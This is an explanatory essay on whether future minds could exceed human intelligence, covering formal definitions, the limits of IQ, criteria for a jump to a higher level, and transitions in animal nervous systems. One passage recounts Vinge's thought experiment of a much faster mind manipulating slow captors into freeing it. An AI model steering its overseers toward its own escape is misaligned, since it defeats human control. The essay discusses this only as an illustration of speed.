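# Can future minds exceed human intelligence, and what would count as a jump to a higher level?

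## What does it mean for one mind to be more intelligent than another?

Superintelligence is the usual name for a hypothetical mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. It might be a biological descendant of today's people, with a brain improved by selection or engineering, or it might run on a computer. Writers on the subject tend to claim both that future minds may be more intelligent than any human and that the difference may come as a jump to a new level. After such a jump, a mind could do or grasp things that people could not with any practical amount of time or resources. The first claim could be true and the second false if future minds were only somewhat better at everything people already do.

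Both claims go back decades. The mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and pointed out that such a machine could design better machines, since design is one of those activities. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, introduced the idea of a jump by separating a human-like mind that merely runs faster ("weak superhumanity") from something stronger. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would ever reach a human insight after a thousand years of doggy living. The astronomer Martin Rees, quoted in The Marginalian (2017), holds that present humans are certainly not the summit. In a contribution to Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?*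 (2014), he suggested more tentatively that parts of reality may need a post-human intellect to understand them, just as Euclidean geometry is beyond other primates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, described a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains "in every significant cognitive domain". He discussed improving brains through drugs and genetic selection, as well as building intelligent machines.

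All four assume that "more intelligent" still means something once the comparison leaves the human range. Does it?

### Three definitions

People who do well on tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, spatial reasoning or memory tend to do well on the others too. The psychologist Charles Spearman called the common factor *g*, for general intelligence, and some psychologists use the word "intelligence" to mean *g*. Others prefer a list of separate abilities. The two views are compatible, and a popular compromise puts *g* at the top of a hierarchy, with narrower talents such as musical sense below it.

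*g* is hard to apply beyond people because it describes how scores vary across a human population, and the same abilities may not go together in minds built differently. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter point out that a computer program could consist only of routines for continuing number sequences, matching shapes and solving verbal analogies. Such a program might earn a respectable IQ and be next to useless at anything else. These puzzles work as a test for humans because people who score well on them almost never have such narrow abilities.

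Their own proposal starts from ten definitions by psychologists, and boils them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turn the phrase into mathematics. An agent (the mind under test) and an environment (the task) take turns. The agent sends an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. The score is:

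$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is one environment. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has no program much shorter than itself. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity. $\Sigma$ adds up the weighted rewards across all environments in $E$, and the total, $\Upsilon$ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

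A toy example makes the formula easier to understand. Suppose only three environments exist, with invented complexities (a real board game would need far more than six bits), and two agents play them. Agent A specializes in games, while Agent B is a modest all-rounder.

| Task | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat one rewarded action | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
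| Alternate between two actions | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Win a board game | 6 bits | 0.0156 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

An agent's score is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by its weight. A gets 0.075 + 0.0375 + 0.0156, or about 0.128. B gets 0.2 + 0.075 + 0.0016, or about 0.277. B is more than twice as intelligent on this measure, even though A plays the board game perfectly and B hardly plays it. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards and picks the best one nine times in ten.

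With equal weights on the three tasks, A averages 0.53 and B averages 0.50, so the order flips. The ranking therefore depends on the weights, and Legg and Hutter defend theirs by appeal to Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this motivation for the measure. Another concern is that $K$ depends on which idealised computer runs the programs. Switching computers changes $K$ by no more than a fixed number of bits, but ten bits are enough to change a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

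The formula offers an absolute scale. Scores don't depend on a reference population, and the ratio of two scores has a plain arithmetical meaning. But nobody can compute the scores, because nobody can compute $K$ in general. AIXI, the theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score, can't be computed either. Legg and Hutter admit that they don't know how high a human would score. Much of the brain is specialised for handling input from human senses, so they think people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

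In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence differently, as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, after allowing for what it knew at the outset, how much it practised, and how far the new tasks differ from the ones it practised on. If two chess players start with the same knowledge and reach the same strength, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million, they are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent. Legg and Hutter's formula also gives slow learners a lower score, because they miss out on reward while they learn, but it makes no adjustment for knowledge that a designer built in.

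These definitions can disagree about future minds. A system that had far more practice than any person could outperform people at every task it was given and still learn each new thing less efficiently than a child. It would be a superintelligence, because that word refers to performance. Whether it would be more intelligent than the child depends on the definition, and it seems better to state which one you are using than to argue about the word.

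### Why an IQ of 1000 means nothing

People use IQ to compare minds, and it seems like the natural scale. The original quotient, introduced by the psychologist William Stern, was a child's "mental age", as estimated by a test, divided by the child's true age and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Doubling a score on that scale had a literal meaning, but psychologists have since discarded mental age, which never suited adults.

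Modern IQ scores rank people relative to one another. Test-makers fit the scores of a reference group to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, in the United States, a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 130 is therefore two standard deviations above the average, higher than the scores of roughly 98% of people.

An IQ of 140 is twice an IQ of 70 only because of where the test-makers put the mean. If they had chosen a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, two people with the same abilities as before would score about 767 and 300, and the ratio would be more than two and a half.

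An IQ of 1000 would lie sixty standard deviations above the mean, which on a bell curve is a rank of one person in roughly 10<sup>784</sup>. Among the eight billion or so people alive, the top rank corresponds to an IQ of about 195, so a higher score doesn't correspond to any rank among them. Anyone who credits a future machine with an IQ of 1000 has therefore said only that it is very clever. Adding machines to the reference group would not fix the scale because, as Legg and Hutter note, some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the whole distribution would shift with each advance in technology.

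IQ tests are among the most reliable instruments in psychology, and they predict academic performance well. But they measure differences within the human range, and this question concerns minds outside it.

### Kelly's objection

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) thinks a better scale would not help, because intelligence is a bundle of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale. He argues that people wrongly picture it as a single quantity, like loudness, that rises from a small animal to a genius and could rise further. He invites the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, but there is no accepted measure for doing so. By his account, a squirrel remembers the exact location of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could match, and a pocket calculator is exceptionally good at arithmetic. He concludes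 that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

He also argues from engineering that nobody can optimise every dimension at once, so a mind built to do everything will lose to specialists. He compares this with two hundred years of industry, after which machines as a class run faster, lift more and cut better than people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does physically.

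Kelly is surely right that intelligence has many dimensions, at least across species, but his conclusion doesn't follow from that. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses baseball as an example. Playing center field takes running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major-league center fielder is vastly better at it than the post's author because he is better at each of these skills. When one thing is at least as good as another on every dimension and better on some, it dominates the other, and we can rank them without deciding how to weigh the dimensions.

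A reader fairly objects in a comment under the post that everyone knows the component skills of center field, but we have no such list for intelligence. Strict dominance is also arguably too demanding a standard. If remembering where acorns are buried counts, no human is more intelligent than a squirrel. Kelly may accept that, but most people would take it as a sign that the standard is wrong. This is presumably why definitions of superintelligence use phrases like "virtually all domains" and "significant" domains, which require a mind to be ahead on nearly everything that matters and leave out skills like the squirrel's.

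A weighted average, such as Legg and Hutter's formula, requires someone to decide how much each task matters. The ranking of the toy agents above flipped when the weights changed because A was better at one task and B at the other two. Now add an agent C that earns 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0 on the three tasks. C beats A under any weights, as long as the first two tasks have some weight. The realistic case lies between these two, with one mind leading on ninety-nine dimensions and trailing on one. If its leads and its deficit are all the same size, the hundredth dimension would have to carry more than half of the total weight to reverse the ranking. The choice of weights is therefore a real problem when two minds are close, but it matters less as the gap widens.

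Garfinkel, Brundage and seven colleagues (2017) published a parody of this whole line of argument on April Fools' Day. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* claims to prove that no machine will ever be larger than a human. They ask what "human-level largeness" could mean, since it might refer to height, volume, weight, or even the logarithm of girth times the square of height. There are infinitely many metrics, they argue, so any future machine will surely be larger than people on some and smaller on others. In a footnote, they concede that lamp posts exceed human size in narrow dimensions, but explain that the predictions concern "some more general notion of largeness".

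The joke shows that having many metrics doesn't make a comparison meaningless, since we can meaningfully call a whale larger than a human. But it can't show that intelligence is like size in the way that matters here, which is that the different measures usually rise together. Height, weight and volume do so in most of the objects people compare, which is why nobody argues about whales. Mental abilities also rise together among humans. Whether they do so across minds of different construction is an empirical question, and the acorns and the calculator are evidence that they often don't.

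Part of Kelly's case holds up. A single score can hide uneven abilities, so any claim that one mind exceeds another should list the tasks it covers. There may also be no single day on which machines overtake people. Princeton CITP expects them to pass us gradually, on more and more dimensions, and considers that process long under way. The argument from trade-offs is weaker, because trade-offs constrain minds that have the same resources. A mind with more resources can be worse than the best specialist on every dimension and still be better than a human on all of them, and the claim is only about exceeding humans.

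Finally, he predicts that no single entity will do everything we do better than we do it. He may be right, but he already assumes that minds can be meaningfully compared one task at a time, and the definition of superintelligence requires only that.

### Better than whom, with what, and how fast?

"Human level" can refer to a wide range of abilities. Good's machine had to surpass any man, however clever, and Bostrom's had to surpass the best human brains. Even that standard is ambiguous, because the best chess player and the best surgeon are different people, and a mind that matched both in their own fields would have no human equal overall. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Legg and Hutter among its authors, defines two widely separated levels. Artificial general intelligence roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks,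 while artificial superintelligence must outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts at virtually everything. A machine well ahead of every living physicist would meet Good's standard in physics but might still do less physics than the profession as a whole.

Tools further complicate the comparison. Vinge remarked in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence. Textbooks and software keep improving what people can do, so "human performance" is not a fixed standard. Genewein and colleagues point out that if people may use any tool they can build, they can always match a superintelligence by building one and handing it the task. The parody makes a similar argument that humans can never be too small because they can stand on a chair. To avoid this problem, the DeepMind report uses a hypothetical comparison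 group of tens of thousands of experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The date is arbitrary, as any cut-off would be, but without one the comparison has no fixed meaning. The machine's tools should be specified too, including its search engines and calculators.

Which of two minds seems more intelligent can also depend on how much time they have. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, and another that spends its first 80 rounds exploring for 0.2 each before it discovers how to earn 1.0. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but the explorer catches up at round 640 and stays ahead after that. Which agent is better therefore depends on how many rounds they play. With no time limit, blind trial and error solves a great many problems, and few would call that intelligence. Under the DeepMind report's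 standard, a superintelligence must beat the experts and also finish sooner, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

A machine that answers in an hour what takes a team a month is faster than the team, but it may also cost more. Whether to compare them at equal time or at equal cost depends on the purpose. Cost matters little to someone asking what a mind could ever achieve, but it is central to whether the machine will replace the team. Cost comparisons also go out of date. Genewein and colleagues give a deliberately cautious estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If that trend held, a run costing a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years. A machine that does worse than the team at equal cost this year could therefore do better a few years later without having become more intelligent.

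## What would count as a jump to a higher level of intelligence?

"Jump" can mean a sudden change or a difference in kind, where one mind has an ability another lacks altogether. People who talk about superintelligence often mean both, but either can happen without the other.

A chess program that loses to a club's champion on an old laptop could beat her in every game the next day if the club moved it to a computer a thousand times as fast. The change would be sudden, but the program would be the same. The laptop would have found the same moves if given a thousand times as long for each one.

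Small changes can add up to a large difference in ability, as they did in the evolution of nervous systems. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, describe the evolution of animal minds as mostly incremental. Most of the cellular machinery in nerve cells, such as the ion channels that carry their signals, is older than nerves. Nobody comparing one generation with the next would have noticed a jump. But a sea anemone, which has a simple net of nerves and no brain, can learn to associate one stimulus with another, while the learning they describe in single-celled organisms is simpler, such as getting used to a harmless stimulus.

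Forecasters tend to use "discontinuity" for progress far above the previous trend in a short time. Bostrom expected machines to take less time to go from human level to superintelligence than to reach human level, but he thought the change would matter just as much if it were gradual. The pace of progress is fairly easy to measure, but it is harder to say what would put a new mind on a higher level. The literature offers at least five criteria.

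### Distance

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He uses "AI++", or superintelligence, for a machine that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He argues that AI+ would lead to AI++, but one can accept his definition of AI++ without accepting that argument.

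The definition needs a scale on which the sizes of gaps mean something. Suppose a mouse scores 1 point on a test and the best human scores 1,000. The gap is 999 points, so an AI++ must score at least 1,999. On a logarithmic scale, where each extra unit means ten times as many points, the mouse gets 0, the human gets 3, and an AI++ needs at least 6, which is a million points on the original test. Both scales rank every mind in the same order, but an AI++ needs about 500 times as many points under the second.

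Chalmers concedes that if his argument for superintelligence works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, so he restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitive judgements. But intuition doesn't help much, because hardly anyone has an opinion about how many times more intelligent a physicist is than a mouse, even though nearly everyone would rank the physicist far higher.

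He also shows how to compare minds without a general scale, by using a specific capacity such as programming. This avoids arguments about what intelligence is, but a mouse can't program at all, so there is no mouse score to measure from. The comparison is probably so vivid because readers think of all the things a mouse can't do rather than a large number of points. So although the definition is officially about distance, much of its force comes from differences in kind.

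A machine would clearly meet this criterion if it kept the required lead on every scale the testers had agreed on in advance. If its lead were enormous on one scale but modest on another that seemed just as reasonable, the claim would be doubtful. Even a clear success would not settle whether the machine's intelligence differed in kind from human intelligence, because it could achieve that lead by having much more of the abilities people already have.

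### Reach

Chalmers assumes that extra speed, with no other relevant change, doesn't make a mind more intelligent. Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at very high speed illustrates why someone might think so, since most readers will agree that even a thousand years of a dog's thinking wouldn't produce human insight. Vinge allows that the dog's mind might do better if someone "cleverly rewired" it first.

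This suggests a criterion. The higher mind has greater reach if it can do some task that the lower mind would still fail at, however much the lower mind were sped up, with nothing else about it changed.

Bostrom's 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so well that they far outperform any existing mind or group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better. Extra speed can't extend reach by this criterion, because the test already gives the lower mind as much speed as it needs. A collective can do things that none of its members could do alone, but its advantage over a human organisation may just be more members and better management. Quality superintelligence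 best fits the idea of greater reach. Bostrom had guessed in his 2009 essay that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter more than processing power or memory capacity, though they are harder to predict.

Speed still matters. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly, so a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for them. Vinge has little doubt that within a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could offer "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He calls this speed advantage only weak superhumanity.

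Most of the advantages that Genewein and colleagues list for digital minds are also advantages of speed or organisation. Such minds can read, write and process information faster, copy themselves exactly and share what they learn. The larger working memory on their list is more likely to extend the range of problems a mind can solve, because extra time may not help with a problem that requires keeping fifty things in mind at once.

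The criterion is meaningful only with a time limit, such as Vinge's thousand years, in place of "any amount of time". With unlimited time, blind trial and error would produce every string of a hundred letters, one of which might state the insight that the dog needs. There are about 3 × 10<sup>141</sup> such strings, and a trillion guesses a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10<sup>30</sup> of them. Even if the dog produced the right string, it wouldn't recognise it.

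An experimenter can't watch a person work for a thousand years, but can give people an hour, ten hours and a hundred hours on a set of problems and see whether they improve. If their success rate levels off near zero while a machine solves the problems, that suggests the machine can solve problems people couldn't solve however long they had. If they keep improving with more time, that suggests the machine is only faster. A plateau isn't conclusive, because tired or bored people also stop improving on tasks they could do.

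### Comprehension

Under the comprehension criterion, one mind is on a higher level than another if it uses at least one idea that the other can't learn, no matter how good the teacher or how long the course. Failing to learn an idea is much stronger evidence of a difference in level than failing to discover it, since very few people could have invented calculus but millions of teenagers have learned it. Martin Rees described a gap of this kind when he suggested that parts of reality may be as incomprehensible to us as Euclidean geometry is to other primates.

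The AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2012) starts from Wittgenstein's claim that we couldn't understand a lion even if it could talk. A lion lives on the same planet as we do, but its biology and values make its world different from ours. Shanahan asks how much more inscrutable the successor of a human-level machine would be if its cognitive sophistication were significantly greater. His approach has the advantage of relying less than Chalmers's on a single scale of intelligence. But a mind can be inscrutable just because it is foreign. Nobody supposes that lions use concepts too advanced for zoologists, who have learned a lot about them, so inscrutability alone doesn't show a higher level of intelligence.

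To test the criterion, a machine could spend years teaching an idea to the ablest students available. It would first have to show that the idea is useful, for example by using it to make predictions that people can check. Otherwise gibberish would pass the test, since nobody can learn gibberish either. If student after student could repeat the definitions but never apply the idea to a new case, that would be evidence of a gap in comprehension, though not proof, because the machine might be bad at teaching humans. A single student who learned to use the idea would show that it is not beyond humans as a species. Some philosophers think the human mind is permanently closed to certain concepts, and others think it has no such limits.

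### Architecture

A mind might also count as a new kind because of how it is built. Biologists use the term "major transition" for a structural change that alters what can evolve afterwards. Barron and colleagues give chromosomes as an example. Genes on one chromosome replicate at the same time, which reduces conflict between them, and genes that work well together end up in the same offspring. These immediate benefits were modest, but organisms with chromosomes could later build networks of genes and develop in ways that separate replicating molecules could not.

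They propose to identify transitions in cognition the same way, by changes in computational architecture. A mind's computational architecture consists of the basic operations, representations, memory and control flow from which its processes are built. Control flow is how information moves through the system and determines what happens next. They identify five such transitions in the history of nervous systems.

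Barron and colleagues think that identifying jumps by impressive new abilities, such as language, favours whatever strikes humans as important and leads to a dilemma. If a new ability was useful as soon as it appeared, ordinary natural selection explains it and there is no need for a special category. If it became useful only to distant descendants, selection can't explain why it evolved, because selection doesn't favour traits for their future benefits. A structural change avoids the dilemma because it can spread by saving energy or making a brain more robust, and then make new abilities possible later.

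They also mention a comparison from computer science that makes the idea more exact. A finite automaton is a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Suppose one with ten states has to check whether every opening bracket in a text has a matching closing bracket. The text might begin with any number of opening brackets from zero to ten. That makes eleven cases for ten states, so at least two must leave the machine in the same state. It will treat those two alike from then on, so it will give the wrong answer for one of them. Running it faster won't help, and a machine with a hundred states would still fail on texts with more opening brackets. A Turing machine, which can read and write on an unlimited tape, can handle any number of brackets.

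A structural change would be evidence of a jump if it were followed by abilities that the old structure had never produced, even with more size, training or selection. If enlarging the old structure later produced the same abilities, the change would look like an efficient way to get them rather than a transition. The new mind may not be better at many things at first, so people may recognise the jump only long afterwards.

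### Superiority to organised humanity

The last criterion compares the new mind with people working together. Genewein and colleagues require it to outperform tens of thousands of experts, a group the size of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts have ten years and the technology of 2010, and the new mind must beat them in a tenth of that time or less. A machine that only matched human experts across domains would not meet this standard. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, doesn't meet it either, because it excels in only one domain.

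The bar is high, but a machine might meet it by running many copies of an expert-level program. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years put in 200,000 person-years, as much work as 200,000 copies of a program would do in one year if each worked as well and as fast as one expert. If the copies coordinated better than people do, they could conceivably outperform the group even if no copy were better than a good human specialist. Genewein and colleagues would not object to this, since they treat intelligence as a continuum, count a collective of millions of copies as a single system, and say that they don't need a very precise threshold.

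Nobody can run the experiment as described, since it would need a large workforce with no technology newer than 2010. A rough substitute is to test the system on problems that a field of about that size has already worked on for a decade without success. A system that solved most such problems, in many unrelated fields and in under a year each, would have a good claim to a higher level of intelligence. The claim would fail if ordinary research groups still did better in a wide range of domains. This test is easier to pass than the original experiment, because researchers in a real field divide their attention among many problems, while the hypothetical experts all concentrate on one.

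Genewein and colleagues also consider a test that someone could run directly, comparing a system working alone with the same system assisted by a large group of people. The system would count as superintelligent if the people made virtually no difference. The researchers decided against this definition, which may set the bar much higher because people amplified by AI might still contribute something far into the superintelligent range. They also worry that readers would conclude humans had become obsolete, although people would still be needed to direct the work towards results they find worthwhile.

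### Many small gaps

The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, compares the designs of animals and machines with the requirements those designs have to meet. The result need not be a number or a total ordering, such as the ladder from mice to humans to future minds that the phrase "higher level" suggests. It could resemble a good consumer report, which describes what each product does well or badly and in what conditions. Sloman suggests trying to understand the whole variety of minds by looking for the major gaps between designs and asking what changed from one side to the other. He calls these gaps "discontinuities", meaning differences in structure, not the pace of change.

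In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, Sloman distinguishes reactive systems, which respond to what they sense outside and inside themselves, from fully deliberative systems, which can also construct several possible sequences of actions, compare them and store the best for later. There are many intermediate cases. A threatened insect may have one mechanism that triggers fighting and another that triggers fleeing, and the stronger signal determines which it does. The insect selects between options without representing a plan. Sloman also notes that every deliberative system must be built from reactive parts.

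On this view, the space of possible minds contains many small gaps, rather than being a smooth continuum or two regions with a single border. Two designs may each have crossed a gap that the other has not. For example, one machine might make elaborate plans but be unable to monitor its own reasoning, and another might have only the second ability. Neither is at a higher level than the other, so anyone who talks about "the next level" should say which gap they mean.

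People can also easily underestimate a simple design. Sloman was surprised to read that a purely reactive robot would be helpless if an obstacle blocked its path to a target, because he had spent years teaching students how such robots get around obstacles. Claims about reach can go wrong in the same way because they depend on knowing what the lower mind could never do.

Sloman's argument counts most strongly against the distance criterion, which needs a single scale. It counts less against the idea of a jump, because some gaps can matter more than others. Barron and colleagues offer a reason to single some out, based on how much becomes possible after crossing them. An overall score can also rise smoothly despite gaps. If a system acquires a thousand abilities, one per day and each all at once, its average score across them rises by a tenth of a percentage point per day. Genewein and colleagues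 can therefore be right about the continuum and Sloman about the gaps.

### Writing and chess

Two sisters with equally good brains grow up apart. One learns to read and write and always has paper. The other lives in a society without writing or other permanent records. Is the writer's mind on a higher level than her sister's?

What counts as a jump to a higher level of intelligence depends partly on whether the paper a thinker writes on is part of the mind. Bostrom lists notepads among the external aids that boost our "effective intelligence". Chalmers goes further and allows that a brain in a sophisticated enough environment could form an "extended mind", with capacities far beyond those of the brain alone. We can suppose, then, that the paper is part of the mind.

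The writer has not jumped to a higher level by the standard of distance. Both sisters can hold a conversation, plan a journey and settle a quarrel, and averaged over everything they do, the writer's lead is tiny compared with either sister's lead over a mouse. The writer would do much better on a test that only involved recalling exact figures a year later, so the result depends on choosing the tasks sensibly.

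The writer does have greater reach. She can keep track of what each of 100,000 people owes, even when the amounts change every day. Her sister can't, and a faster brain wouldn't help her, because she lacks a reliable place to keep the figures. But ten thousand people without writing could manage the same accounts if each remembered ten debts, so the writer's reach exceeds her sister's but not that of an organised society without writing.

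If the test is comprehension, the answer is the opposite. The sister can learn to read, and then her lack of writing won't keep her from understanding any idea in the writer's books. Without paper, she might lose her way in a very long proof, but she could still understand each step.

Writing also looks like a change of architecture. It adds a memory that the writer can extend, reread and revise, much as the tape does for the automaton, and it is hard to imagine advanced mathematics or science developing without it. Barron and colleagues write about nervous systems, but they say the concept of a computational architecture could apply to other information-processing systems. The change is much smaller if only the brain counts as part of the system. Writing also does not enable one person to outperform organised humanity, because that includes tens of thousands of experts who can write too.

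Writing therefore counts as a jump by two of the five criteria, so people who agree on every fact about writing could still disagree about whether it raised humans to a new level of intelligence.

A chess engine fares differently under these criteria, even if only chess matters. The distance criterion can't be applied, because a mouse has no chess rating. The engine probably doesn't meet the comprehension criterion, since grandmasters train with engines and adopt many of their ideas. It is built differently from a brain, but a conventional engine never learns anything except chess, so its structure hasn't opened up new kinds of ability. It would beat any committee of grandmasters who had no computers, and in far less time. Genewein and colleagues would still exclude it because it is narrow, and the experts in their comparison would have the strong engines of 2010 anyway.

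Suppose that a chess engine examines ten million positions before each move and scores them by a simple rule. A person with enough paper could follow the same procedure by hand. At one position a minute, without sleep, each move would take 19 years and a forty-move game would take about 760. A sufficiently accelerated human could therefore play as well as this engine, so the engine has no greater reach. Vinge's dog, by contrast, could not follow the instructions even in the thousand years Vinge gave it. But no real player has 760 years. If a level jump requires only that people can't do the task in practice, the engine has made one in chess through speed alone.

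## Has evolution produced jumps in intelligence before?

People descend from animals that had no brain and, further back, from single cells. A sponge that lived a million times faster still couldn't learn geometry, so evolution has already crossed some very large gaps in ability. It may have done so through a few structural changes that each opened up a new range of abilities, or through a huge number of small improvements, none more important than the rest.

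### What chromosomes made possible

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry did much to establish the idea that a few evolutionary changes stand apart from the rest. In 1995 they listed eight "major transitions", which produced the first cell-like compartments, chromosomes, DNA, cells with a nucleus, sex, multicellular bodies, animal colonies, and human societies with language. According to *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?* (Saberi, 2025), they counted a change as a major transition if it either joined things that used to reproduce separately into a larger whole or changed how organisms store information and pass it on.

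Chromosomes are a good example because they have an obvious disadvantage. Genes were probably separate molecules at first, and each replicated on its own. A chromosome of three genes takes three times as long to copy as a loose gene, so loose genes should outcompete chromosomes inside any one cell.

Joining genes into chromosomes helps when a cell divides. Suppose an early cell has two copies of each of three essential genes, and each daughter cell gets three of the six genes at random. Of the 20 ways to pick three genes out of six, only 8 include one of each kind. In the other 12, both daughters lack an essential gene and die. If the same six genes form two complete chromosomes and each daughter gets one, both daughters always survive.

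Szilágyi, Kovács and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells*, simulated populations of such cells, but with harmful mutations and less tidy cell division than in this example. Chromosomes spread in every case they analysed. In one run with three essential genes, about half of all genes ended up on chromosomes with one copy of each, and only about 6% stayed loose. When chromosomes couldn't break, two-gene chromosomes spread first, and three-gene chromosomes then displaced them.

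Chromosomes also affected what could evolve next. In the simulations in *Early evolution of efficient enzymes and genome organization*, cells with fully formed chromosomes evolved specialised enzymes, but cells with loose genes didn't, even when they had only three reactions to catalyse.

These are models, but *Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes* (Ueda, Mizuuchi and Ichihashi, 2023) reports something similar in the laboratory. The experiment began with two RNA molecules that depend on each other, one coding for part of an enzyme that copies RNA and the other for an enzyme that makes one of RNA's building blocks. The researchers kept them in tiny droplets of water in oil, which they repeatedly diluted, merged and split. By the end of 79 rounds, some molecules carried both genes joined end to end, and the pattern of their mutations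 suggested they had been replicating as a separate lineage. These joined molecules were still less than a tenth as common as either single-gene molecule. The droplets also contained protein-making machinery from modern bacteria, so the experiment shows that linked genes can arise and persist, but is much weaker evidence of how likely this was on the early Earth.

Some biologists and philosophers would keep only the first criterion, the formation of a larger whole, which would remove sex and human language from the list. By that standard, no change in a brain could be a major transition, because it doesn't combine several animals into one. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* emphasises this criterion in asking whether humans are poised for a further transition. A tightly bound group of people and machines might satisfy it even if none of its members became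 more intelligent. Saberi prefers to list transitions in cognition separately. Like the original transitions, they widen the range of things that can evolve.

### Five ways to wire an animal

Barron and colleagues look for such changes in nervous systems, especially in their control flow, or how information moves through them. They identify five transitions, each of which produced a new architecture.

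The hydra, a small freshwater relative of the jellyfish, has a *decentralised* nervous system. It has no brain, only a net of nerve cells throughout its body, and signals pass mostly between sensors and nearby cells that produce movement. Before nerves evolved, signals had to spread through a body chemically, which is slow and imprecise over long distances. A nerve net supports habituation, in which an animal gets used to a harmless stimulus, and sensitisation, in which it responds more strongly after being disturbed. Some single-celled organisms can already habituate, so the gain in learning may have been modest at first. But a net can later divide into specialised circuits. The hydra has three, one that narrows its body, one that pulls it into a ball and one that stretches it out in response to light.

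A flatworm has a *centralised* architecture. Its main sense organs cluster at the head, next to paired clumps of nerve cells that act as a simple brain. Information flows mainly in one direction, from the senses to the brain and then down nerve cords to the rest of the body. Because signals from different senses meet in one place, an animal can learn about combinations of them. Experiments with worms have found cross-modal recall, in which a cue to one sense brings back something learned through another. They have also found blocking, in which an animal that already knows a smell predicts food learns little about a light that comes on with it.

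Insect brains are *recurrent*, meaning that the output of one stage returns to an earlier stage and affects what happens there next. A signal can therefore keep circulating after the stimulus has gone. This gives the insect a form of working memory and lets it learn that one event follows another even when there is a gap between them. These loops also let the brain use a copy of its own movement commands. When a fly turns, the whole scene sweeps across its eyes, and the brain can use the copy to cancel out the motion the fly caused.

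In vertebrates, several recurrent systems run in parallel and influence one another. Barron and colleagues call this a *laminated* architecture. The name refers to the flow of information, not to visible layers; in birds, for example, the relevant part of the brain consists of clusters. When a mammal acts, loops between the cortex and the basal ganglia select a worthwhile goal, and loops between the cortex and the cerebellum refine the movement needed to reach it. With practice, some of the control shifts from the cortex to the cerebellum. The animal can also predict the consequences of an action over several timescales before acting, and it may be able to do the same for the actions of others.

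Barron and colleagues call the fifth architecture *reflective*, and their example is the human brain. In computing, reflection is a program's ability to read and change its own code. Similarly, someone who keeps making mistakes in long division might decide to check every subtraction before the next step. This change to her procedure will help her with sums she has never seen, and she can explain it to a friend in one sentence. Barron and colleagues take no position on whether reflection required language or language required reflection, but they think language made new forms of reflection possible. Language also lets groups divide up computations too complex for any one member.

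The evidence for these differences in wiring is uneven. Researchers have mapped the connections in the brains of fruit flies and nematode worms, and found that loops dominate the fly's brain, while the worm's is mostly one-way with some loops. Reflection is harder to tie to anatomy. Barron and colleagues attribute it to "virtual" representations of control, generated particularly in the frontal lobes, that can modify the brain's own control flow. This comes close to defining a transition by an impressive ability, which they set out to avoid.

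### Cheaper first, cleverer later

Barron and colleagues hypothesise that all five structures spread mainly because they saved resources rather than because they made animals cleverer. Nervous tissue uses a lot of energy. A human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its daily energy, so a mutation that lets a brain do the same job with less energy can be useful immediately.

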